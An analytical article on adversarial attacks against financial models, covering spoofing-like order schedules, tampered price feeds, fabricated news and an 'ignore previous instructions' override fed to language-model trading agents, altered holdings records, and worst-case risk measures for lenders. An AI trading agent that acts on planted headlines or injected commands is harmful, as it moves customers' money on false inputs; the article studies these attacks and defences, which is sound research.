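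No real attacker could have achieved these results, because the attack used the correct answer, knowledge of the model, and the whole minute of data, including data from after the first orders. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also computed fixed order schedules, which set the time of each order and its distance from the best price. An attacker can prepare such a schedule from past data and use it without knowing what the market will do next.

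A schedule of orders computed using the neural network for Ford stock, with the orders making up 0.8% of the order book, changed 36% of that network's correct forecasts to the answer the attacker chose. The same schedule changed 40% of the LSTM's correct forecasts, although the LSTM was not used to compute it. The LSTM had seemed fairly robust in the first experiment, probably because its gradients were of little use for computing the attack.

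These percentages exclude forecasts that were already wrong, which were nearly two-thirds of the total. A trader acts on those forecasts too. If the schedule turned a mistaken "up" into a "down", the trader's position reversed, but the fooling rate doesn't include that reversal. The paper doesn't report the share of all positions that changed, which could be higher or lower than 36%.

The search also produced order patterns resembling spoofing, the practice behind the JPMorgan fine. In one example, most of the orders were far from the best price, where other traders were unlikely to accept them. Another pattern used sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders to make the model forecast a fall. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as feigned downward momentum, but sell orders raise the weighted average, so the pattern ends with the average rising. A more likely explanation, which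 they give elsewhere in the paper, is that the model forecast a drop back to the average's earlier level.

The average cost of under $1 is probably too low. The simulation treats an order as filled as soon as any trade occurs at its price, and it assumes that nobody reacts to the order. In a real market, buyers tend to accept a sell order when they expect the price to rise, so the attacker would often sell just before a rise. Individual losses can also be large even if the average is near zero. If half of a $24,000 set of orders gets filled and the price then moves 1% the wrong way, the attacker loses $120.

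### Tampering with the price feed

An attacker who controls the data feed can alter a model's inputs without placing orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) considered a dishonest or hacked broker that sends its customers slightly wrong prices. They tested three neural networks that use 25 minutes of a large US company's share prices to forecast whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. For each stock, they computed one fixed pattern of changes from three days of past prices, then added it to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or less than 4 cents on a $141 share.

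The networks forecast a rise more than 92% of the time when the pattern was added. A pattern computed for one network worked about as well on the other two, probably because all three processed the raw prices with the same code. Nehemya and colleagues did not test whether a pattern made for one stock would work on another.

The 92% makes the attack look stronger than it was, because the networks seem to have forecast a rise about half the time anyway. The paper also reports a more informative measure, which was 40–44% under the pattern and 16–18% under random changes. It describes this as the share of misclassified inputs, but the networks got a third of their forecasts wrong with no changes at all, so it must be the share of forecasts that changed. The 16–18% is high for errors of 0.02%, which suggests that many forecasts were close calls.

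Nehemya and colleagues don't report profits, but a rough calculation shows how an attack could affect them. Suppose a trader bets $1 million on each forecast, the price moves by 0.1% either way, and two-thirds of the forecasts are right. The average gain is $1,000 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about $333 per forecast before trading costs. If an attack makes every forecast a rise, and rises and falls are equally common, the average gain drops to zero. The trader's signed exposure, which averaged about zero before the attack, stays at $1 million long. To make the trader lose money on average, the attacker would have to time the attack, for example by switching the pattern on when they expect bad news.

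Retraining the model on data that included 40% altered prices reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered prices from almost 70% to a little under 60%. A trader could instead check for altered prices by comparing several brokers' data, but that costs money, and small timing differences between brokers would cause some false alarms.

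### Who gains when a trader loses?

In Miot's *Adversarial trading* (2021), other traders react to the attacker's orders. The simulated market has 40 investors, who each only buy or only sell, and one market maker, who offers to do both and earns the difference between the two prices. The market maker raises its prices when the order book contains more buy orders than sell orders, and lowers them when it contains fewer. The attacker can't see this rule, so it trains a logistic regression to predict the next price move, then uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to decide where to place small orders.

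The attacker's carefully chosen orders cut the market maker's average profit from 177,000 to about 119,000. Random orders of the same size cut it to about 126,000, so the careful choice accounts for only about 7,000 of the roughly 58,000 fall. The attacker lost about 50,000. The investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000, saving them 80,000 in total.

An attack can therefore harm its victim without making the attacker any money, so a real attacker would want a more profitable one. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to real markets, because this market maker moves its prices by 10% whenever the book is even slightly imbalanced.

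### From forecast errors to trading profits

*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) included a trading simulation. A network used 30 days of changes in Google's share price to choose between buying and selling, with the correct choice determined by the price two weeks later. FGSM altered each daily change by up to about $4.55, the size of an average day's movement. Cross-entropy rose from 4.95 to 18.72 and the simulated profit, which the paper shows only in charts, fell. Altering just one of the 30 days, by up to $10.42, reduced profit by about half as much.

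The cross-entropy figures are hard to interpret. A model that always gave a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, so a score of 4.95 suggests that the network often assigned high probabilities to wrong outcomes before the attack.

The paper's clearest profit figures come from a different experiment, which swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on 10% of the training data. The swap turned a final profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915 while accuracy fell only slightly, which shows how loosely profit is tied to accuracy. This experiment tests poisoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of altered prices.

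The attack on prices would also be difficult to carry out by trading. Each day's price change appears in 30 consecutive inputs, and the attack altered each input separately, so it could raise Tuesday's change in one input and lower it in the next. Someone who controlled the data feed could do that, but a trader who moved the real price on Tuesday would have the same effect on Tuesday's change in every input that includes it.

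### False news and programs that read it

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses this case to introduce a newer risk: AI agents built on language models can now read such a post and trade on it without human approval. In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts.

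The alteration can be very small. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a study in which researchers fooled price-prediction models by quoting an influencer's tweet with one or two words changed. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, hid text in headlines so that a person wouldn't see it but a language model would still process it. According to Wang and Saxena, one day of such headlines cut a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

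Wang and Saxena attacked trading agents with ordinary, visible sentences. Their main agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received prices, technical indicators and news about one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Over 3,750 runs, fabricated news changed the decision 62% of the time. Two of the false reports, about a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed it in every run for every stock. Tricks such as the command "ignore previous instructions" worked only 14% of the time. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, none changed.

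They also found that the arrest report's success rate fell from 100% to zero when they removed the named source or the urgent wording. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. This may be right, but they tested each wording on only one stock, with five runs.

Stronger models were only somewhat less vulnerable. On five of the most effective attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item was labeled as adversarial, which a real attacker wouldn't do, but it changed its decision 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline.

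An altered input can change a trading agent's decision without reversing its position, for example by making it cancel a purchase, which leaves the account with no exposure. When the agent already owned the stock, every attack appeared to fail, but only because the agent was about to sell anyway.

### When a successful attack makes the victim money

Wang and Saxena also ran the agent for two months on past prices, with $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. In one version it kept reading false good news, and in the other false bad news. The table shows how the results of each version differed from a run without an attack. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from an earlier peak.

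| Stock | Good news: profit | Good news: drawdown | Bad news: profit | Bad news: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Average of six stocks | +$1,309 | +7.9 points | −$309 | −4.1 points |

Each false report of good news led the agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares, more than one and a half times the customer's own money. A 10% fall in the price would have cost the customer at least $1,600. The customers profited on average because most of the stocks happened to rise, and Micron alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. False bad news reduced both profit and drawdown because it kept the agent out of rising stocks.

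Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tested a team of agents trading Apple shares in November 2021. One agent read social media posts, two others read news and company accounts, and a coordinator combined their views. When 75% of the posts the first agent read were false and negative, the team's return for the month fell by 4.4 percentage points. When a single agent did all the work, its return fell by 5.2 points with only 15% of the posts false. When the team had two coordinators, its return never fell by more than 2.4 points.

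The ranking of the three designs is useful, but the losses depend on the month. Apple's share price rose about 10% in that period, so posts that discouraged the agents from buying were bound to cost them money. In a falling market, the same posts could have saved money. Sua and colleagues argue that adding more months would mainly make the estimates more precise. That may be true of how far the agents' opinions shift, but more months could easily change the sign of the effect on profit.

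In Wang and Saxena's tests, the success rate of false news also depended on how the team was organized. False news succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent, but only 9% of the time when three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views before a trader acted. When the three analysts debated with one another, the rate was 74%, and the debate seems to have made one false report look like a consensus.

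### How concentrated do the positions become?

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured positions as well as profit. Agents were each given $5,000 to trade about 100 large US stocks over one October. The results below are for an agent that could choose its own tools and steps.

| | No news | Real news | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 7.8% | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| Maximum drawdown | 2.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
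| Average share of money invested | 75% | 84% | 69% |
| Largest holding, average | 26% | 43% | 41% |
| Largest holding, peak | 39% | 80% | 77% |

Giving the agent real news concentrated its portfolio far more than falsifying the news did. The false news halved the return and reduced the amount invested, but left concentration almost unchanged. A bank that looked only at the attacked run would see 77% of the money in one stock and might wrongly blame the attacker for this.

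A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its result without an attack. But in their other experiments, this type of agent earned only 0.9% and 1.0% when it wasn't attacked. Either the false news greatly raised the agent's return or the runs aren't comparable, so this result is weak evidence that a fixed sequence protects an agent from false news.

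In another test, the researchers replaced the price feed with one that showed Microsoft falling to $200 and Apple to $100. At these false prices, the agent spent $1,900, or 78% of its cash, on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the feed showed $520.54 and $258.45, apparently close to the real prices, and the agent sold everything. The original purchase would have cost $4,929 at the second day's prices, about twice the agent's cash. A real broker would have refused the order or lent the difference, and a loan would have left the agent with 2.6 times the exposure it intended.

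The largest loss in the paper, 61%, came from tampering with the agent's record of its own holdings rather than with news or prices. The altered record still listed shares the agent had sold, so it kept selling until it had built up a huge short position. Its average exposure was about 6.5 times its capital. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, was still 1.98, which is normally very good. The ratio uses a simple average of daily returns, and a few enormous gains can keep that average positive while the account shrinks. For example, a gain of 100% followed by a loss of 80% averages +10% a day but leaves only 40% of the money.

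### Can a backtest show what an attack would cost?

The language-model studies use backtesting, which replays past prices. A backtest measures the agent's immediate decision most reliably. If an agent buys $16,000 of shares after reading a false post and would otherwise have bought none, its exposure has risen by $16,000, whatever the market does next. The profit or loss from that trade is much less certain, even when the agent is too small to affect prices.

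A backtest can understate the loss from false news, partly because its price history comes from a market in which nobody published that news. Suppose a program owns 160 shares worth $100 each and receives a false report that the company's chief executive has been arrested. In the backtest, it sells at $100 and can buy the shares back at $100 once the company denies the report, so it loses nothing. In a real market, other readers might push the price down to $95 before the program sells, and the price might then recover to $100. Buying the shares back would then leave the program with an $800 loss.

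A language model's training data can also distort the results. Sua and colleagues gave their agents only information that was available on each day, but GPT-4o-mini was trained on text written after November 2021, which may have included how Apple's shares performed. This could inflate the system's performance when it isn't under attack and exaggerate the losses caused by the false posts. Testing on months after the model's training ended would avoid the problem.

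Backtests are least reliable when many agents react together. Wang and Saxena estimate that one forced order of $16,000 in a thinly traded share costs an agent $5 to $20, because the order itself moves the price. They treat that range as an upper limit for the larger companies in their backtest. They put the total cost across agents at roughly $10 times the number of agents, but acknowledge that the true total would grow faster. If 100 agents placed the order at once, and the price moved in proportion to the total, each would pay about $1,000 instead of $10, and their combined loss would be $100,000 instead of $1,000. The false post would cost the attacker no more than before, but to profit from the price move, the attacker would need money to trade with and a way to sell before the price fell back.

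## How is worst-case risk measured without choosing one attack?

Most of the loss figures so far come from particular attacks, and the next fraudster may work differently. Another approach starts with P, the distribution of records that a lender normally sees, and considers every distribution Q within a set distance of it. The worst-case risk is the highest average loss under any of them:

worst-case risk = max of E_Q[L] over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ radius

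Here L is the loss on one record, and E_Q is the average when records follow Q. Researchers call this distributional robustness. The worst-case risk depends on how they measure distance. Relative entropy measures changes in how often each outcome occurs, while the Wasserstein distance measures how far the records have moved.

### Changing how often losses happen

If p is the probability of an outcome under P and q its probability under Q, the relative entropy of Q with respect to P is the sum of q × log(q/p) over all outcomes. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a loan that either defaults or is repaid, going from a 4% default rate to 8% gives

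0.08 × ln(0.08/0.04) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) = 0.0555 − 0.0392 = 0.0163

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, propose measuring a portfolio's model risk as its highest expected loss within a chosen radius η. There are infinitely many distributions to search, but the problem reduces to finding a single number θ. Their solution, rewritten in terms of losses instead of profits, is equivalent to

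worst-case E[L] = inf over θ > 0 of ( log E_P[exp(θL)] + η ) / θ

where "inf" means the lowest value the expression can reach or approach. Let L be 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so that E_P[exp(θL)] is 0.96 + 0.04 × exp(θ). With η = 0.0163, a θ of 0.5 gives 8.4% and a θ of 1 gives 8.3%. Each is a valid upper limit on the default rate. The lowest value, 8.0%, comes at θ = 0.736. If each default costs $6,000, a radius of 0.0163 therefore allows the expected loss on a loan to double from $240 to $480.

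The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θL) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here, that roughly doubles the weight on defaults. In a portfolio with losses of different sizes, the largest losses gain the most weight.

Expected shortfall (ES) is also a worst case of this general kind. Breuer and Csiszár point out that it is the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, each of which keeps only some of the original outcomes. At the 95% level, the outcomes kept must have a total original probability of at least 5%. Breuer and Csiszár consider many of these distributions too extreme to be plausible alternatives to the original. Keeping only the worst 5% of outcomes gives a relative entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0, which is more than 180 times the relative entropy between default rates of 4% and 8%.

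The 50 altered applications from the earlier lending example show how cautious the relative-entropy bound can be. The lender thinks it has 800 loans with a PD of 4% and 50 with a PD of 8%, but the 50 really have a PD of 25%. The relative entropy between the lender's assumed distribution and the true one is only 0.0077, because the error affects 6% of the loans. At that radius, the worst-case expected loss is about $355,000, compared with a reported figure of $216,000 and a true one of $267,000. The bound therefore covers the true loss, and the lender can calculate it without knowing which applications are false. But the possible shortfall under the bound is $139,000, while the actual one is $51,000. The worst case is larger because it spreads extra defaults over all 850 loans, which raises the expected loss more for the same relative entropy than concentrating them on 50.

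For some portfolios, the worst-case expected loss is infinite. Breuer and Csiszár prove that this happens at every radius, however small, if E_P[exp(θL)] is infinite for every positive θ. It can't happen with an ordinary loan, because the lender can't lose more than the borrower owes. But it does happen when a trader sells borrowed shares whose price follows the lognormal distribution used in standard option models.

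Relative entropy also can't measure a change that introduces a record P rules out. Suppose P is the lender's list of 1,000 past applications. If one applicant adds $1 to their income, the new record isn't on the list, and the relative entropy is infinite. Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge this limitation but don't think it is a serious obstacle in practice. It is more serious for a lender worried about false applications, because relative entropy can describe a higher default rate among existing kinds of applicant but not an income that nobody has reported before.

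### Moving the records

The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average change needed to turn each record in P into its match in Q, over all possible ways of matching them. Adding $1 to one income out of 1,000 gives a tiny distance instead of an infinite one.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the worst case within a radius δ is

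worst-case E[L] = inf over λ ≥ 0 of ( λδ + E_P[ max over y of ( L(y) − λ × c(x, y) ) ] )

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing record x into record y. One can read λ as a price. For each record, an imaginary adversary looks for the change that adds most to the loss after paying λ per unit of cost. If the price is too low, the adversary changes too much, and if it is too high, they leave part of the budget unspent. The formula needs averages only over P, which the lender already has.

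A simple bound follows when the loss has a limited slope, meaning that it never changes by more than K per unit of cost. At a price of K, no change is worth paying for, so the inner maximum is just the original loss and

worst-case E[L] ≤ E_P[L] + K × δ

Suppose the size of a change to an application is the largest shift in any input, measured in standard deviations. In the logistic credit model whose weights add up to 4, a change of size 1 can move the log-odds by at most 4. The PD moves at most a quarter as fast as the log-odds, so it can change by at most 0.01 for a change of size 0.01. With a $6,000 loss on default, K is $6,000, so a radius of 0.01 can raise the average PD × $6,000 by at most $60 per application. It can also lower that average by at most $60, which matters more here because dishonest applicants want a lower PD.

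Exposure jumps at the cut-off, so its slope is not bounded. For cases like this, Blanchet and Murthy showed that, under fairly general conditions, the worst-case probability of an event equals the original probability that either the event or a near miss occurs. The radius determines how close a near miss must be.

Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, the other 200 are evenly spaced from zero to one standard deviation away from approval, and the adversary's budget, δ, is 0.001. The adversary does best by altering only the 20 refused applicants closest to approval, who are within 0.1 standard deviations of it. They need to move by 0.05 on average, which uses the whole budget (20 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.001). The approval rate rises from 80% to 82%, and exposure rises by $200,000.

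The Wasserstein worst case can also be infinite. Blanchet and Murthy show that this happens if the loss grows faster than the transport cost, which measures how far the data is moved. For example, the loss on some option positions grows with the square of the price change, so the worst case is infinite if the transport cost is only proportional to the change. A transport cost that also grows with the square can make the worst case finite.

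### Large changes to a few records

The general version of the Wasserstein limit is

( average of distanceᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ δ

where the distance is how far each record moves. The exponent p determines whether a few records can change a lot. Take 100 records and a δ of 0.1. With p = 1, the adversary can move ten records by 1 unit each and leave the rest alone. With p = 2, they can move only one record that far. As p approaches infinity, the limit applies to each record separately, so no record can move by more than 0.1. This last case is the familiar rule that an attack may alter every input by up to ε, and its worst case is adversarial risk.

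A small p seems closer to loan fraud, in which most applicants are honest and a few lie a lot. The choice of p makes a large difference. In the example with 200 refused applicants, an average budget of 0.001 got 20 of them approved, while a separate limit of 0.001 per applicant would get almost nobody approved. However, the average budget lets the adversary use the unused budgets of 99 applicants on one other applicant. Applicants who act alone can't pool their budgets like this, although a broker with many clients might.

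### A neural network that hedges an option

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. A bank that sells an option can hedge, or offset some of its risk, by trading the share. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated price paths how much of the share to hold on each trading date. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) apply the Wasserstein approach to such networks in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*.

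The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would move every price path by the same amount. The paper's attack lets each path move by a different amount, with larger moves where a small change raises the loss quickly, and keeps the whole set of paths within the radius. The experiments repeat this step 20 times. The main test uses the Heston model, in which a share's volatility varies randomly as well as its price. The table gives the expected shortfall (ES) of the hedging loss for an ordinarily trained network.

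| Radius δ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices altered | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.14 | 2.45 | 4.58 | 8.07 |
| Prices and variance altered | 1.93 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 2.47 | 4.59 | 7.74 |

A radius of 0.1 raises the loss by more than a quarter, and a radius of 0.5 roughly quadruples it. For radii below 0.1, the correlations between prices on different days hardly change, so a bank that checked only those correlations would probably see nothing wrong.

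The formulas for the worst case are exact, but researchers usually can't solve the inner maximisation exactly for a neural network. They use a gradient search instead, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case, as with PGD. For example, at a radius of 0.5, the attack on both prices and variance did less damage than the attack on prices alone. The joint attack could have left the variance unchanged and done at least as much damage, so the search must have missed stronger attacks.

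The altered paths also change the prices at which the bank trades and the amount it owes on the option, whereas an attacker who tampered with a data feed would change only the network's inputs. The experiment therefore measures the cost of hedging in a different market, which is a broader problem than false data.

He and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of original and attacked paths, or on attacked paths alone. A network trained with a radius of 0.1 had a slightly higher loss of 1.98 without an attack. But its loss rose only to 2.25 under an attack of the same radius, and to 4.32 under an attack of radius 0.5. This training took about ten times as much computation as usual.

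The method also helped on unaltered test paths when training data were scarce. In the Heston model, it cut the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86 with 5,000 training paths and from 2.20 to 2.11 with 20,000. With 100,000, the loss barely changed, from 1.950 to 1.947. In the Black–Scholes model, where volatility is constant, the gain was about 0.1% even with 5,000 paths. Much of the benefit in the Heston model therefore seems to come from preventing the network from fitting a small sample too closely. A remedy that needs less computation, such as stopping the training earlier, might have achieved some of it.

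The tests on real prices gave mixed results. He and colleagues simulated training paths from a model fitted to share prices before 8 March 2020. One training set used fixed parameters. The other drew them from ranges seen since 2008, which is an existing way to make deep hedging more robust. They tested the networks on 300 windows of 30 days between March 2020 and September 2021. The table shows an exponential measure of hedging loss, where lower is better.

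| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters, ordinary | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Parameter ranges, ordinary | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Parameter ranges, adversarial | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training reduced the loss by 8% to 42% with fixed parameters, but made it slightly worse for all five companies with parameter ranges. In a separate test on a single price path per company, starting on 9 March 2020, the training again helped all five with fixed parameters, but only three with ranges. The researchers suspect that the historical ranges were out of date.

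The 300 windows overlap heavily and contain fewer than 20 separate periods, so they provide less evidence than 300 independent tests would. The prices were also unaltered, so these tests show how well the networks performed in a changing market, not under attack.

### How small a change would break the limit?

Breuer and Csiszár, like Glasserman and Xu (2014), fix the radius and look for the highest loss. In *Reverse sensitivity testing* (2019), Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas instead choose an unacceptable rise in value at risk (VaR) or ES, then find the distribution with the smallest relative entropy that produces it.

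For VaR, the smallest change that breaks a limit is simple to calculate. Suppose a bank's simulated losses give a 95% VaR of $1 million, and a VaR of $1.1 million would break an internal limit. If 2% of the simulated losses are at least $1.1 million, that share has to rise to 5% to break the limit. The smallest change multiplies the weight of each of these scenarios by 5/2 = 2.5 and the weight of all the others by 95/98 = 0.97. Its relative entropy is 0.0163, which happens to be the same as the distance between default rates of 4% and 8%.

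The bank can then compare each input before and after the reweighting. If the average default rate on loans from brokers rises from 6% to 11%, but house prices hardly change, the bank should look at its brokers first. Pesenti and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated insurance company with two lines of business, uncertain inflation and a reinsurer that might not pay. They raise its 90% VaR by 10% by reweighting the same 100,000 scenarios instead of rerunning the model, which saves a lot of time for institutions whose models take hours to run.

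For VaR, the weights are also the same for a family of distance measures that includes relative entropy, so the bank doesn't have to defend its choice among them. A drawback of VaR is that a $1.2 million loss and a $60 million loss get the same extra weight. Pesenti and colleagues also solve the problem for ES, which accounts for the size of those losses. In both cases, the method can only reweight scenarios the bank has already simulated. If none of them includes a wave of false applications, the bank won't learn from the method that such a wave could break the limit.

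Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, reverse the question and let records move as well as change weight. They look for the smallest combination of moving and reweighting that raises a model's average penalty to a chosen level. Two settings determine how much each kind of change counts toward the total, and making one of them infinite rules out that kind. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the main input to the calculation is the smallest change to each record that would make the model wrong on it.

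A lender could ask the same question about exposure. In the example with 200 refused applicants, suppose an unplanned $500,000 of lending, or 50 loans, would be unacceptable. The 50 refused applicants closest to approval are within 0.25 standard deviations of it and need to move by 0.125 on average, or 0.00625 averaged over all 1,000 applications. The lender can repeat the calculation for another model and choose whichever requires more change to reach the same exposure.

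### Random changes and typical fragility

Wells Fargo's model-risk team uses random changes instead of the worst ones. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) altered each record 100 times and recorded how far the prediction moved. Their main measure is the root mean square of these movements for each record, averaged over all records.

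They added random noise to numerical inputs, usually with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the input's own. The noise followed the correlations in the data, so inputs that normally rise together also tended to rise together in the altered records. A second version added less noise where many customers have similar values. For categories such as education, they allowed only combinations that already appeared in the training data.

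The table shows results for numerical inputs in the Taiwan credit-card data.

| Model | AUROC on unaltered test data | Average movement | Average movement, noise adapted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |
| XGBoost | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |

The movements are hard to interpret by themselves. If they were changes in probability, 5% noise would move the average prediction by more than 40 percentage points, so they are probably in log-odds or some other unit. Prakash R and colleagues recommend the measure mainly for comparing models, but even the ranking depends on which inputs change. When the team also altered categories, the neural network became the least stable model because it relied more on them. They preferred XGBoost overall because it still predicted best on the altered data.

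Such a test reveals little about the effect of deliberately chosen changes. In the first section's example with 44 inputs, chosen changes lowered the log-odds by 0.22, while the largest fall in 100 random attempts would be about 0.08. The chance that a random attempt moves all 44 inputs in the direction that lowers the log-odds is about one in 18 trillion. Prakash R and colleagues mention that a bank could report the largest movement among the 100 instead of the average and call this a worst-case measure, but it would cover only the changes the bank tried.

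### Could anyone produce the worst case?

The main objection to distributional worst cases is that real attackers may be unable to cause them. In the relative-entropy example, the worst case included extra defaults among honest borrowers, which nobody can cause by lying on their own application. In the Wasserstein examples, the adversary could change any input, including a credit bureau's records, and knew exactly how far each applicant was from approval.

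An argument for a distributional bound is that it doesn't require a model of the attack. If a lender tests against forged payslips, the result doesn't measure its exposure to other attacks. The bound covers every attack within its radius, and can also cover honest errors or a recession. This is an advantage when the lender can calculate the bound exactly, as it can for a scorecard. The advantage is weaker for a neural network, where the result depends on how well a particular search works.

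The lender can also use the cost function to rule out some impossible changes. Blanchet and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing the true outcome, so an adversary can't turn a good borrower into a defaulter by moving records. They also test one input at a time by assigning an infinite cost to changes in all the others. A lender could likewise set an infinite cost for editing bureau data, or for any record whose instalment doesn't match the loan amount. It could also set the other costs in dollars, as Kireev and colleagues do for individual attacks, and the radius would then be the average amount spent per applicant.

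These restrictions can lower the bound considerably. Suppose 100 of the 200 refused applicants have past defaults that no permitted change can outweigh, and the other 100 are still at evenly spaced distances from approval. With the same average budget of 0.001, the adversary can get about 14 applicants approved instead of 20, which lowers the maximum increase in exposure from $200,000 to about $140,000. But the lender has had to decide what applicants can change, which is already part of an attack model. If the lender is wrong about the bureau data, because applicants can pay to join a stranger's card account, exposure could rise by more than the lower figure.

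### Choosing the radius

The measured worst-case risk depends largely on the radius, which the formulas don't determine. Breuer and Csiszár say that users have to choose it by hand. One way to judge a relative-entropy radius is by how many loans a lender would need to detect a change of that size. A rise in the default rate from 4% to 8% corresponds to a radius of 0.016. With fewer than about 120 loans, the two rates wouldn't be statistically distinguishable at the usual 5% significance level, so that radius is reasonable for a very small lender. A lender with 10,000 loans would easily detect the difference.

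A lender can also set the radius from its own history. If its default rate averages 4% and reached 6% in its worst year, the relative entropy between the two rates is 0.0045. A radius of that size covers another year as bad, but it has no particular connection to what fraudsters might do.

The deep-hedging study tried several radii and kept the one that worked best on separate validation paths. When the attack altered only prices, the best radius fell from 0.3 with 5,000 training paths to 0.01 with 100,000. This decrease makes sense if the radius is meant to correct for scarce data, since a larger sample gives a better picture of the market. The same method would be a poor way to set a radius for protection against fraud, because collecting more data doesn't make fraudsters less capable.

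The random audit described earlier would be more informative for setting a Wasserstein radius. Blanchet and Murthy note that any way of pairing records from two distributions gives an upper limit on the distance between them. The audit pairs what each applicant reported with what the lender verified. If the 30 false applications it found among 1,000 overstated income by an average of half a standard deviation, and everything else was accurate, the distance is at most 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, not counting forgeries that pass the audit.

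A radius based on an audit in a quiet year may also be too small for a bad year. If a lender set its relative-entropy radius at 0.0077, enough to cover 50 disguised borrowers, its worst-case expected loss would be about $461,000. If all 200 risky applicants disguised themselves in the same way, the true expected loss would be higher, at $492,000. Covering all 200 takes a radius of about 0.026, which raises the worst-case figure to $626,000.
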